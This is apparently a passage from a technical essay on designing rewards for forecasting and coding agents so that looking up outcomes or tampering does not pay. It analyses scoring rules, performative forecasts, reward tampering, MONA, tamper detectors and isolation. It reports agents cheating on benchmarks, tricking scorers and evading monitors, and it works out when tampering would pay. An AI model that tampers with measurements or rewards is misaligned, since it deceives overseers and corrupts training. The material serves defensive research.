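The trainer can fix this by closing the question retroactively. Once it knows when the announcement came, it sets the closing time to just before 16:00 on Tuesday and ignores everything later. The model that did research still earns 0.18, and the one that waited earns nothing. But choosing the closing time after learning the outcome can distort the honest forecasts that remain.

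### When retroactive closing is fair

Metaculus allows retroactive closing only when nobody knows in advance when the event will happen and the outcome doesn't depend on the timing. A rocket launch usually qualifies. Bad weather may delay it by a week, but the delay is little evidence of whether the rocket will work, so the question can close just before the launch, whenever that is.

A snap election doesn't qualify, because the governing party tends to call one when it expects to win. A question asking when the number of working satellites will pass 5,000 doesn't qualify either if it closes retroactively when the 5,001st goes up, because the closing date is then the answer. Metaculus approved some questions with retroactive closing clauses like this one, but now ignores those clauses.

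The dividend question fails the same condition because only a "yes" can close it early. Almost any question about whether something will happen by a deadline fails it too. For events that occur at a steady rate, this is because a "yes" becomes less likely the longer nothing happens, as Metaculus's earlier draft policy explained.

When a trainer reuses old questions, an early closing date also hints at a "yes", so the model should see only the original deadline.

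### Averaging over the weeks a question stayed open

Retroactive closing distorts forecasts by changing how much each one counts. In the earlier example, an event has a 5% chance of happening each week for ten weeks, so a "yes" is about 40% likely at the start. The model forecasts at the start of each week until the event happens or the ten weeks run out, and the trainer averages its scores over the weeks the question stayed open.

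If the event happens in week one, the first forecast determines the whole score. If it never happens, the first forecast counts for only a tenth. The event first happens in week k with probability 0.05 × 0.95ᵏ⁻¹, and the first forecast then has weight 1/k. Multiplying these and adding up the ten weeks gives the total weight on "yes":

A = 0.05 × (1 + 0.95/2 + 0.95²/3 + … + 0.95⁹/10) ≈ 0.1306

The weight on "no" is

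B = 0.95¹⁰/10 ≈ 0.0599.

Under the Brier score, the best first forecast p minimises A(1 − p)² + Bp². Setting the derivative to zero gives

p = A/(A + B) ≈ 0.69.

The log score gives the same answer. A model that believes 40% therefore does best by saying 69%, which cuts the first forecast's expected contribution to the penalty by 27%. The distortion fades as the deadline approaches:

| Week | True probability | Best report |
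|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 69% |
| 2 | 37% | 57% |
| 5 | 26% | 34% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% |

Human forecasting sites have made this mistake. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found it in the scoring of Good Judgment Open and other sites that use the same software. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves as "no" after a year. The opening forecast that scores best is 74%. They also give 99.86% as the best report when an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, but they made an arithmetic error. Their formula gives about 88%, which is still far above 1%.

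The company behind Good Judgment Open told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It had raised it during a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, but the other participants voted to keep the rule. It is less clear whether the rule changed people's forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen show one question, about Thailand's prime minister leaving office, on which the crowd's initial forecast was too high, but one example isn't enough to tell whether the incentive or ordinary misjudgment was the cause.

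A milder version could enter training through *Forecast-Dojo*'s square-root rule for the number of forecast dates. If an early "yes" shortens the period available, the trainer samples each remaining week more heavily than in a question that runs to its deadline. In the ten-week example, the best first-week report would then be about 53%.

### Fixing the weights in advance

The remedy is to give each week a weight of one tenth from the start. Weeks after the event score zero, so late lookups still earn nothing, but those weeks still count in the average. The first forecast then has the same weight whatever happens, so A is 0.0401, B is 0.0599, and the best report is 40%.

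Metaculus uses this method and calls it score truncation. Its FAQ gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of being fired this week after a review, and otherwise a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. An honest forecast this week is therefore 24%. If the average stops when Alex is fired, forecasting 99% this week and 5% afterwards earns an expected 68 points, while forecasting honestly earns 36. With truncation, forecasting honestly earns 56 and exaggerating earns 48.

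Forecasters dislike truncation because someone who correctly predicts an early event gets few points for it. In training, truncation gives questions that settle early less influence on the model. The method also assumes that the model can't affect when the event happens. If weeks after the event carry no penalty, an agent that can make the event happen sooner can shorten the period in which it loses points.

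### Dropping answers that came too late

Most training rollouts end in a single forecast, so there is nothing to average. The equivalent is to drop every rollout that finished after the event. On Wednesday, the trainer would score answers to the dividend question only if the company hadn't yet made its announcement.

Even under this scoring, the model has a reason to search. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the company has announced a dividend by Wednesday and, if it hasn't, a 20% chance that it will by Friday. A model that doesn't check the news on Wednesday should estimate a 44% chance of an announcement by Friday. But its answer counts only if the company hasn't announced a dividend yet, and in that case the chance is 20%. A rollout that searches and finds no announcement will answer 20%, and its average Brier penalty will be 0.058 lower than if it had answered 44%.

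Rewording the prompt removes this bias, but not the one from labels that never arrive. If the trainer tells the model to assume the company hasn't announced anything yet, both rollouts should answer 20%.

Trainers often don't know exactly when news first became public, so they may also want to drop answers from the last few hours before the recorded time. This creates a new bias, because only questions that end in "yes" lose those answers. In the ten-week example, if trainers drop the forecast from the week of the event, every remaining week-ten forecast is scored against a "no", so the best report for that week falls from 5% to 0%.

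A conditional question avoids this. On Wednesday evening, the trainer asks, "If the company announces no dividend before noon on Thursday, will it announce one by 17:00 on Friday?" If an announcement comes before noon on Thursday, the trainer cancels the question. The gap protects against late or missing timestamps, and it applies equally to both answers. Metaculus also annuls its conditional questions without a score when the condition fails. However, the trainer loses every question that settles during the gap.

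### Subtracting a reference forecast

*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, compares each agent with the Polymarket price at the answer deadline. Its Alpha Score is the market's Brier penalty minus the agent's, so an agent that copies the price scores zero. By Wednesday the price will also reflect the dividend, so looking it up may seem to give an agent no advantage.

But the trainer subtracts the same amount from every rollout on the question. If the price is b and two rollouts report p₁ and p₂, the difference between their rewards is

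[(b − y)² − (p₁ − y)²] − [(b − y)² − (p₂ − y)²] = (p₂ − y)² − (p₁ − y)².

The price cancels out. Take Wednesday's group from earlier, in which three rollouts answered 60% and one found the announcement and answered 99%, with the market at 95%:

| | Each 60% forecast | The 99% lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Negative Brier reward | −0.1600 | −0.0001 |
| Reward relative to the market | −0.1575 | +0.0024 |
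| GRPO advantage with either reward | −0.04 | +0.12 |

Sempere and Lawsen make the same point about people. A forecaster can't control the crowd's score, so subtracting it doesn't change the best report. *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) shows that subtracting the market's return also leaves the best strategy unchanged for a trading agent whose trades don't move the market. The subtraction makes the reward less noisy, but GRPO already gets much of that benefit by subtracting the group's mean.

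The reference matters more when an agent can choose its questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier penalty should avoid uncertain questions, even when it knows their exact probabilities. If its average is 0.16, it should answer only questions with a probability below 20% or above 80%. Settled questions are best, because a forecaster who knows the answer can get a penalty of zero. But if the score is measured against a market price of 5%, knowing that the answer is "no" gains only 0.0025. The agent then has little reason to choose a settled question once the price reflects the answer, though it still has a strong reason to find one before that happens.

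### Paying trading profits

Trading profit also compares a forecast with the market, but it can rank forecasters differently from the Brier score. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes an event with a true probability of 60% and a market price of 50%. One forecaster says 45% and bets on "no", and another says 90% and bets on "yes". The cautious forecaster has the lower expected Brier penalty, 0.2625 against 0.33, but loses an average of 10 cents on each one-dollar contract, while the overconfident one gains 10 cents.

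With a fixed number of contracts, the forecast affects profit only through which side of the price it falls on, so the model has no incentive to be calibrated. But scoring by profit does shrink the reward for looking up the outcome late. Once a "yes" contract costs 99 cents, a rollout that has found the outcome buys "yes" and gains one cent. A rollout that still forecasts 60% buys "no" for one cent and loses it, so the two rewards differ by two cents.

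This depends on the size of the bet. If each rollout must spend a dollar, the uninformed one buys a hundred "no" contracts and loses the dollar, which widens the gap to $1.01. And a rollout that finds the announcement while the price is still 50 cents earns 50 cents on every contract.

### Prices taken after the event

A market may keep trading for hours or days after the outcome becomes public, until the operator settles the contracts. A price recorded one day before settlement can therefore date from after the event.

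Suppose the dividend contract trades at 60% at noon on Tuesday and 97% that evening, and a model forecasts 70% at noon. The forecast beats the noon price by 0.07 but loses to the evening price by 0.089, although the market had no better forecast at noon. A model that looked up the announcement and answered 99% would beat the evening price by 0.0008.

GRPO's advantages would be the same with either price. The late price does harm when the trainer uses it to select rollouts or judge the finished model. A trainer who keeps only the rollouts that beat the market would discard the 70% forecast and train on the lookup. To avoid this, the trainer should use the price at the moment the model answered as the reference, and still drop answers given after the event.

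### Using the price as the target

A trainer could also reward the model for matching the market price instead of the outcome. If the target is Tuesday's noon price of 60%, a forecast of 60% has no penalty and a lookup that answers 99% has a penalty of 0.152. This design passes the test as long as the price comes from before the event. If the target is the evening price, the lookup's penalty is 0.0004 and the forecast's is 0.137, so the lookup scores better again.

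Levy preferred market prices for a different reason, the noise in single outcomes. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe the choice as trading variance for bias, because prices are less noisy than single outcomes but can reflect thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes. The trainer must also hide the price from the model.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* warns that a model trained only on market prices will struggle to beat the market, and recommends training on outcomes as well. Adding outcomes restores some of the reward for looking them up. Suppose the price is 60%, and so is the forecast the model would make without knowing the outcome. If the reward depends only on the outcome, knowing it lowers the average Brier penalty by 0.24. If the price and the outcome each contribute half the penalty,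 a model that knows the outcome does best by reporting the midpoint between them, which is 80% for a "yes" and 30% for a "no". Knowing the outcome then lowers the average penalty by 0.06, a quarter as much.

In general, if the outcome makes up a share w of the penalty, the model gains w² as much from looking it up as it would if the outcome were the whole penalty. A trainer could use this to limit the damage from occasional leaks, but the model would also learn less from cases where the market was wrong.

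### Excluding nearly decided questions

Afifi and colleagues keep only questions priced between 10 and 90 cents, but this filter removes a settled question only after traders have reacted. If the company announces its dividend at 16:00 and the price takes ten minutes to rise, a rollout that searches at 16:05 can find the answer to a question that still passes the filter. The delay may be much longer in a market with few traders.

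The filter also removes open questions with a strong favourite, which a forecaster needs in order to learn the difference between a 91% chance and a 99% chance. A gentler option would be to multiply each reward by 4b(1 − b), where b is the market price when the model answers. The multiplier is 1 at a price of 50%, 0.19 at 95% and 0.04 at 99%. On Wednesday, with the market at 95%, looking up the answer would earn only 0.03 more than forecasting 60%, down from 0.16 without the multiplier.

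This keeps the score proper, because the multiplier depends only on information already reflected in the market when the model answered. It wouldn't work with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would cancel the multiplier.

### Sealing answers before the event

It is simpler to collect answers before the event can happen and refuse any changes. *Foresight Arena* requires agents to commit to their forecasts by a deadline. A trainer that runs the model itself needs only a stored copy of the answers with a reliable timestamp.

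If the forecaster and the scorer don't trust each other, they can use a cryptographic commitment. The forecaster combines its answer with a secret random string and publishes a code computed from both. After the event, it reveals the answer and the string, and anyone can check that they produce the same code. The forecaster can't change its answer after publishing the code, and other agents can't copy the answer before the deadline because nobody can read it until it is revealed.

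Sealing fails if the deadline comes after the event, so the trainer needs to know the earliest time a question could settle. Because some events, such as a resignation, could happen at any moment, the trainer still has to drop late answers. Sealing can't help with replayed episodes, where *TEMPO* checks the dates of the stated evidence for a similar purpose.

The model gets no practice in revising its forecast as news arrives if its answer is sealed. The trainer can provide some of this practice by asking the question again on later days and treating each forecast as a separate question, with its own deadline and a weight fixed in advance.

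### Truthful and prompt forecasts

Agents who take turns updating a shared forecast may also have a reason to hide what they know. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, studies how to make experts report new information truthfully and as soon as they can. The usual scheme pays each expert for improving on the previous public forecast.

Ban gives an example in which this fails. A number will be revealed on Wednesday. An expert receives a clue about it on Sunday, the public receives one on Monday, and the expert receives another on Tuesday. Each clue is equally likely to be too high or too low, always by the same unknown amount, so anyone with one of each can average them to get the exact number. If the expert reveals its clue on Sunday, the public has a 50% chance of working out the number on Monday. If the expert keeps quiet, it has a 75% chance of being able to announce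 the number on Tuesday and collect the reward.

The problem also arises in ordinary cases. Ban proves that when the experts' clues follow a normal distribution, the Brier score never makes honesty the best policy for an expert who reports both before and after someone else. Under the log score, whether honesty is best depends on how the clues are related. The self-resolving market that Srinivasan and colleagues propose avoids the problem by letting each forecaster report only once.

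Ban compares three remedies:

| Mechanism | Truthful | Prompt | Reveals all information | Limited cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone the final forecast's score | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pay each expert only its lowest reward | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Discount scores over time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Discounting multiplies each score by a factor that falls with time, so that an expert who misleads others early loses more than they can gain later. It works when the factor falls steeply enough, except where the outcome and one expert's clue together determine the other expert's clue, as in the Sunday example.

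These results assume that the outcome is revealed only after all forecasts are in. If an expert can look it up first, none of the mechanisms passes the test without a deadline. Rewarding everyone for the final forecast lets one lookup raise the whole group's reward. Giving the lowest reward prevents an expert who has already answered 60% from gaining by the lookup, because it gets the lower of 0.18 and 0.50. But an expert who waits until Wednesday to give its only forecast earns the full 0.68.

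Suppose the discount factor is 1 on Tuesday morning and 0.5 on Wednesday. The reward for a new forecast is its discounted log score minus that of the forecast it replaces. Repeating Tuesday's 60% forecast on Wednesday then earns 0.5 × ln 0.60 − ln 0.60 ≈ 0.26, while looking up the answer and reporting 99% earns 0.5 × ln 0.99 − ln 0.60 ≈ 0.51. Discounting halves the advantage of looking up the answer, from 0.50 to 0.25. The advantage disappears only if the factor reaches zero by the time the event happens, which is equivalent to closing the question.

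### The designs compared

| Design | Does a lookup still outscore an honest forecast? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proper score alone | Yes | Trains lookup on settled questions |
| Payment for each improvement | Yes, earning 0.50 of the 0.68 in the example | Research before the lookup adds nothing to the total |
| Retroactive closing, averaged over the time open | No | Distorts forecasts unless the outcome is independent of the timing |
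| Truncation with fixed weights | No | Needs accurate event times; early events count for less |
| Dropping late answers | No, if the model assumes the event hasn't happened yet | Needs accurate event times; loses rollouts |
| Conditional question with a gap | No | Loses questions that settle during the gap |
| Subtracting a market price | Yes, by the same amount | Needs a market; a late price misjudges honest forecasts |
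| Trading profit, fixed number of contracts | Yes, but by little once the price has moved | Doesn't reward calibration |
| Matching a price from before the event | No | Teaches the market's mistakes; the price must stay hidden |
| Half price, half outcome | Yes, for a quarter of the gain in the example | Learns less when the market is wrong |
| Excluding nearly decided questions | Yes, until the price moves | Loses open questions with strong favourites |
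| Sealed answers before the event | No | No practice in revising; can't be used for replays |
| Ban's discounting | Yes, reduced in proportion to the discount | Needs a schedule steep enough to keep experts honest |
| Ban's lowest-reward rule | Yes, if the expert waits to answer | Needs a deadline; later information goes unreported |
| Ban's group payment | Yes, for the whole group | Pays agents that contribute nothing |

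## Keeping the model from altering the result before it is measured

The scoring designs above take the recorded outcome as given, but an agent that can run code, edit web pages or send messages may be able to change it. It could do so in three ways, which are available for different lengths of time.

| Act | Possible until | Dividend question | Bug repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing the outcome | Settlement time | Publishing a forecast that sways the company's directors | Fixing the bug |
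| Changing the measurement | Label time | Altering the web page that the trainer's program will read | Making the test program report a pass |
| Changing the reward process | The model's update | Editing the stored reward | Rewriting the program that turns test results into rewards |

Influencing the outcome can be what the trainer wants, as when a coding agent fixes a bug, but it is a problem in a forecaster, whose job is only to predict events. The other two acts are reward tampering, and they remain possible after settlement, when the model may already know that it has failed.

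### Forecasts that influence events

Under a proper scoring rule, honesty is the forecaster's best strategy only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that do affect it. In the paper, f(p) is the probability of the event after the forecaster announces p, and a forecast counts as honest if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still accurate after people react to it.

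In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under their formula for f, the honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, with expected Brier penalties of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09 respectively. But if the AI announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run rises to 94.6%, the highest that any forecast produces, and the expected penalty falls to 0.054, the lowest available.

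Weaker influence also distorts forecasts. Suppose f rises steadily, by α for each unit of p. The expected Brier penalty is f − 2fp + p², and setting its derivative to zero gives

p − f(p) = α(p − ½).

The best report therefore differs from the resulting probability by α times the report's distance from 50%. If raising the forecast by ten points makes the event two points likelier (α = 0.2), and the honest forecast would be 80%, the best report is 90%, which gives the event an 82% chance.

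Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper score avoids this problem for every kind of influence. With two possible outcomes, a trainer who knows the maximum strength of the influence can choose a score that brings the best report as close to honesty as desired. But the penalty for a given error must then be exponentially larger at some probabilities than at others, which makes the score impractical. With three or more outcomes, no such score exists. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had earlier found a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate, but in a narrower model with two outcomes and audits.

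The easiest remedy is to keep the forecasts used in training away from anyone who could act on them. A company can't do this if it trains on forecasts that it also shows to users. For that case, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest treating the event's probability as fixed each time the forecast is adjusted towards it. Under suitable conditions, repeating this adjustment leads to an honest forecast. There can be several honest forecasts, and which one the model reaches depends on where training starts.

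GRPO removes part of the incentive to alter the result if the trainer publishes one of four forecasts and scores all four against the same event. The expected penalty for a forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where q is the event's probability after publication. The second term rewards making the event more predictable, but it is the same for all four forecasts, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. The published forecast can still gain an advantage by moving the event's probability away from the other three forecasts. If all four start at the honest forecast and the probability moves in proportion to changes in the published one, this works only if a ten-point change in that forecast moves the probability by more than five points.

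Another approach is to ask for forecasts that depend on how people respond. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of many Covid cases that leads to social distancing and so to few cases. No single forecast is right, but the model can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it. The paper proves that ordinary proper scores still fail in general for conditional forecasts, because the model can influence how people respond, and so which of its forecasts the trainer scores.

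One of their solutions is to base the reward on an unbiased estimate of the forecast's error. For the Brier score, this could be (p − y₁)(p − y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are two independent outcomes with the same probability q. Its average is (p − q)², so the model gains nothing by making the event more predictable. A trainer could use this for a forecast about thousands of similar customers, but not for one about a particular dividend, which a company decides on only once.

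### Paths from action to reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse tampering with causal influence diagrams, which draw an arrow from each cause to its effects and mark the agent's actions and rewards. An agent can gain by influencing something only if it lies on a path of arrows from an action to a reward. For the bug, there are three such paths:

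- action → repaired code → test results → reward
- action → test program → test results → reward
- action → reward program → reward

A causal diagram can prove that an agent has no incentive to tamper with something, by showing that no path of arrows leads from the agent's action through that thing to its reward. If there is such a path, the agent may still have no incentive to tamper, because an arrow only means that influence is possible.

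Everitt and colleagues illustrate the two unwanted paths with a grid on which an agent should bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. In one version, the agent can step on tiles that determine whether diamonds and rocks earn or lose points. An ordinary reward-maximising agent does best by making both earn points and collecting everything. In another version, the reward depends on what a camera sees, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. It then gets the highest reward by covering the whole view with fake diamonds and going to the goal area.

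Their solutions remove the unwanted paths. To protect the reward function, the agent evaluates its future plans with its current function, so it can't score better by changing that function later. But an agent that foresees how a new function would change its own later behaviour may protect the old one, even if it is faulty. On the grid, an agent that starts with a mistaken reward for rocks avoids the user who would correct it. An agent designed to ignore how the correction would change its behaviour doesn't avoid the user, and ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

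To protect the measurement, the trainer could base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on the camera image, since the agent would know if its diamonds were fake. But this works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

A trainer of language models can protect the reward program more simply by freezing its code before the rollout and running it on a machine the agent can't reach. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

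### Why a lead makes tampering pay

Suppose a coding agent's repairs fail 20% of the time. Tampering lowers its reward by 0.3, perhaps because the trainer penalises long rollouts. If the repair would have failed, tampering has a 50% chance of raising the reward from 0 to 1 before that reduction, and it has no effect on the result if the repair would have passed.

If the agent doesn't know whether its repair worked, tampering gains an average of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, less than the 0.3 that tampering subtracts from its reward. If it first runs the repair and sees it fail, tampering gains 0.5, more than the 0.3 subtracted. Tampering only after known failures raises the agent's average reward by 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.04 per task, whereas tampering every time lowers it by 0.2.

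If the agent believes the repair has failed with probability b, tampering is worthwhile when 0.5b is greater than 0.3, so it only needs to be more than 60% sure of the failure. Learning about the outcome before the trainer does therefore gives the model time to tamper and lets it save the effort for tasks where tampering is likely to help.

The timing of real attempts fits this argument. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, had people label 456 agent runs on three public benchmarks. In the runs with cheating, the median first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through, after legitimate work, and the median first success came at 76%. Some of these agents may have turned to cheating because their own solution was failing. Others may have needed that long to find a weakness, since agents also explored their surroundings early in the runs. In August 2026, the independent evaluator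 METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents had worked together to trick the scorer during an evaluation.

### How large a penalty must be

Let d be the probability that the trainer catches an attempt, whether or not it worked, and let −F be the reward for a rollout caught tampering. After a known failure, tampering earns an average of

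0.5(1 − d) − dF − 0.3,

while accepting the failure earns 0. Tampering therefore doesn't pay if

F > [0.5(1 − d) − 0.3]/d.

| Chance of catching an attempt | Penalty needed if tampering costs 0.3 | Penalty needed if tampering is free |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.75 |

If the trainer catches at least 40% of attempts, giving those attempts a reward of zero is enough to deter tampering when tampering itself lowers the reward by 0.3. But the last column may be closer to practice, because tampering can take only one short command, and many trainers don't lower the reward for that.

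False positives weaken the deterrent. If the trainer also gives −F to a share e of honest failures, accepting a failure earns −eF on average, and the denominator becomes d − e. If the detector flags honest failures as often as tampered ones, a larger penalty adds no deterrence, and the detector deters tampering only by cancelling the reward for the attempts it catches.

The chance of detection, d, can also fall as the model trains. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. If d falls from 25% to 10% as the model learns to avoid detection, the penalty needed rises from 0.3 to 1.5.

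### Rewarding each step separately

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose removing the later gain that makes early tampering worthwhile. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that come afterwards. If an agent disables a test at step three and collects the reward at step nine, training reinforces step three. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), breaks this connection:

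1. The trainer divides the task into steps small enough for an overseer to judge.
2. The agent takes a step.
3. The overseer, which may be a person or another model, scores how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
4. The trainer updates the agent's choice of that step using only this approval and any immediate reward.
5. The agent continues, and the trainer treats the next step in the same way.

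Ordinary training chooses step i to maximise rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T, where rᵢ is the immediate reward for step i and T is the last step. MONA instead maximises rᵢ + aᵢ, where aᵢ is the overseer's approval of step i. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but it learns which steps to take from the overseer's foresight, not from how the plan turned out.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that this removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards. In the earlier example, a step that tampers with a later test no longer earns the expected 0.5. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

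They tested MONA in three settings designed to allow cheating over several steps:

In one experiment with MONA, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on the separate tests.

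**Reviewing loan applications.** The same type of model rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the new text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the new text. Given the same finances, it described an English applicant more negatively than a Welsh one. It almost never triggered the monitor and scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without that information, and switching the nationality in the application didn't affect its performance.

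The third setting was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole. The camera would then detect the box and end the episode. But the agent could also block the camera with a box and then earn reward for pushing both into the hole. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended, while agents trained to plan further ahead blocked the camera.

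In the two language-model experiments, both methods received the same scores for each step and differed only in whether later scores counted towards earlier steps. These experiments are therefore good evidence that removing that link stopped the cheating. The grid experiment is weaker evidence for practical use, because the researchers calculated the overseer's approval from a strategy that already behaved as intended.

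### When the overseer can't foresee a good plan

An obvious drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn a good plan if the overseer can't see why its steps are useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took it for a blunder and understood its strength only after the game. An overseer would probably have given it a low score, so MONA would have discouraged it.

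They accept this loss, arguing that when a reward is imperfect, an incomprehensible plan may be brilliant or may exploit the reward, and people may not be able to tell which. They also suggest several ways to reduce the loss. The overseer only has to judge a proposed step, which is usually easier than thinking of it. It can ask the agent to explain the step first, although this gives the agent more opportunity to mislead the overseer. The overseer can also consult a research team or a prediction market.

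Better predictors can also cause problems. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without realising why it would score well.

Another option is to let each step count the rewards from a few later steps. On the grid, planning further ahead compensated for noisy approval, and under some settings the model solved the task without blocking the camera even when the approval was very noisy. When it planned too far ahead, it started blocking the camera again.

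Approval may be better informed if the overseer sees what happened next, but the model can then gain by influencing the result. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and using the result as the approval. The agent learned to sway the frozen model through the tone of its summary, so nationality affected the decisions again. This is a reason for caution about hindsight ratings, although they worked well for Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant. Farquhar and colleagues think hindsight can remedy misleading behaviour in a single step but can encourage cheating over several steps.

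MONA also can't prevent cheating within one step. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns their answers. The trainer has to make the steps smaller or find another way to detect this.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Trainers still have little reason to give up outcome rewards for a forecaster that can't influence the event or its label. If an agent can affect the measurement, the choice depends on whether the trainer trusts the overseer's foresight more than the recorded outcome.

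### Detecting measurements that agree for the wrong reason

A trainer who keeps outcome rewards can make tampering harder by measuring the outcome in several ways. Suppose the trainer gives the reward only if three measurements all show success, and the agent has an independent 50% chance of altering each one. After a failure, an agent that tries to alter all three succeeds only one time in eight. Its gain from tampering falls from 0.5 to 0.125, which is less than the 0.3 it loses by tampering. Three-quarters of the time, it alters some measurements but not others, and the disagreement alerts the trainer.

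This calculation fails if one action can alter all three measurements. Three programs that read the same web page provide little more protection than one. For the dividend question, the trainer could use the company's website, the stock exchange's announcements and a news agency.

If the agent does alter every measurement, the trainer needs some other way to tell real success from fake success. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four early datasets for this problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). One contains short programs in which a robber may take a diamond from a vault. Three measurements check the hardness of the vault's contents, their shine, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and other code overwrites the shine check and the description, so all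 three measurements indicate that the diamond is still there.

The detector starts with a trusted set of simple examples in which people can rule out tampering. The remaining examples have no labels showing which successes are real. One method trains a classifier on a language model's internal activity to distinguish cases with conflicting measurements from trusted ones. Researchers hope that failed and successful tampering look similar inside the model, so that the classifier will also recognise cases where all the measurements agree but are wrong.

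This method beat simple baselines on three of the datasets. It failed on the fourth, where the task was to tell whether a program was correct or merely passed its tests. That dataset is the closest to training a coding agent. The language model had trouble predicting even the test results there, and failed attempts at tampering left no clear evidence to learn from. Roger and colleagues constructed the cases of tampering, so the results don't show whether the method would catch a model that had learned to tamper through training.

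Later work on mechanistic anomaly detection looks more broadly for internal activity that differs from a model's activity on trusted examples. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) found that detectors worked well on some tasks but not others. The research group EleutherAI also reported that, on tasks other than arithmetic, detection was much worse for a Llama model than for a Mistral model trained the same way, and called its results discouraging. A trainer would still need to test such a detector on the particular model and task before relying on it.

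*BenchShield* detects cheating using records from the computer that hosts the agent instead of the model's internal activity. The records show which files the agent changed, what entered the scoring program and where the reward came from. In 144 test runs, it caught 50 of 60 cheating runs and wrongly flagged 3 of 84 honest ones. It gave no verdict on 18 runs, and 96% of its verdicts on the rest were correct. A language model given only the task, the agent's transcript and the result was right 36% of the time.

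At those rates, the deterrence formula gives a penalty of only about 0.1, even if tampering has no other downside for the model. But the cheating runs were replays from agents that had not trained against this detector. A model that trained against it for long enough might learn to evade it, so the trainer would need to keep testing the detector on new kinds of tampering.

### Measuring at settlement and storing the result

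The trainer can also shorten the time for tampering by measuring the outcome as soon as it settles. In the dividend example, the program checks the company's website once, 76.5 hours after the announcement. If it checked every ten minutes and saved the first page that reported the dividend, an agent would have ten minutes to alter the evidence instead of three days. In the bug example, the hidden tests already run in a fresh copy of the project, but the trainer should also shut down the agent's environment before the tests run, so that no program the agent left running can interfere.

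The saved result should go into storage that accepts new records but doesn't allow changes to existing ones, under an account the agent can't use. The trainer then computes the reward from the saved result at the usual label time. It can wait for the rest of a batch, or for the question's deadline, without giving the agent a chance to alter the result.

An early measurement can miss a fault that appears a month later, so the trainer can measure again after a month and keep both results. If the results differ, a person can check whether the software broke, the source corrected an error, or someone altered the evidence.

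Zheng and colleagues estimated how much isolation would have helped in the benchmark tasks they studied. They considered four weaknesses: the agent could see hidden files, change the scoring program's files, pass undeclared files into the scoring, or control where the reward came from. Running the scoring program in a separate environment would have protected 82–95% of the tasks exposed to each weakness. Hiding the program's files until scoring began would have achieved most of this benefit for tasks where the agent could see hidden files. Making task files read-only would have protected only about a third of the tasks where the agent could change the scoring program's files.

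None of the forms of isolation examined solved the problem of scoring programs that treat a crash or a missing result as a success. The trainer has to count crashes and missing results as failures, which also stops a model from avoiding a bad score by breaking the process.

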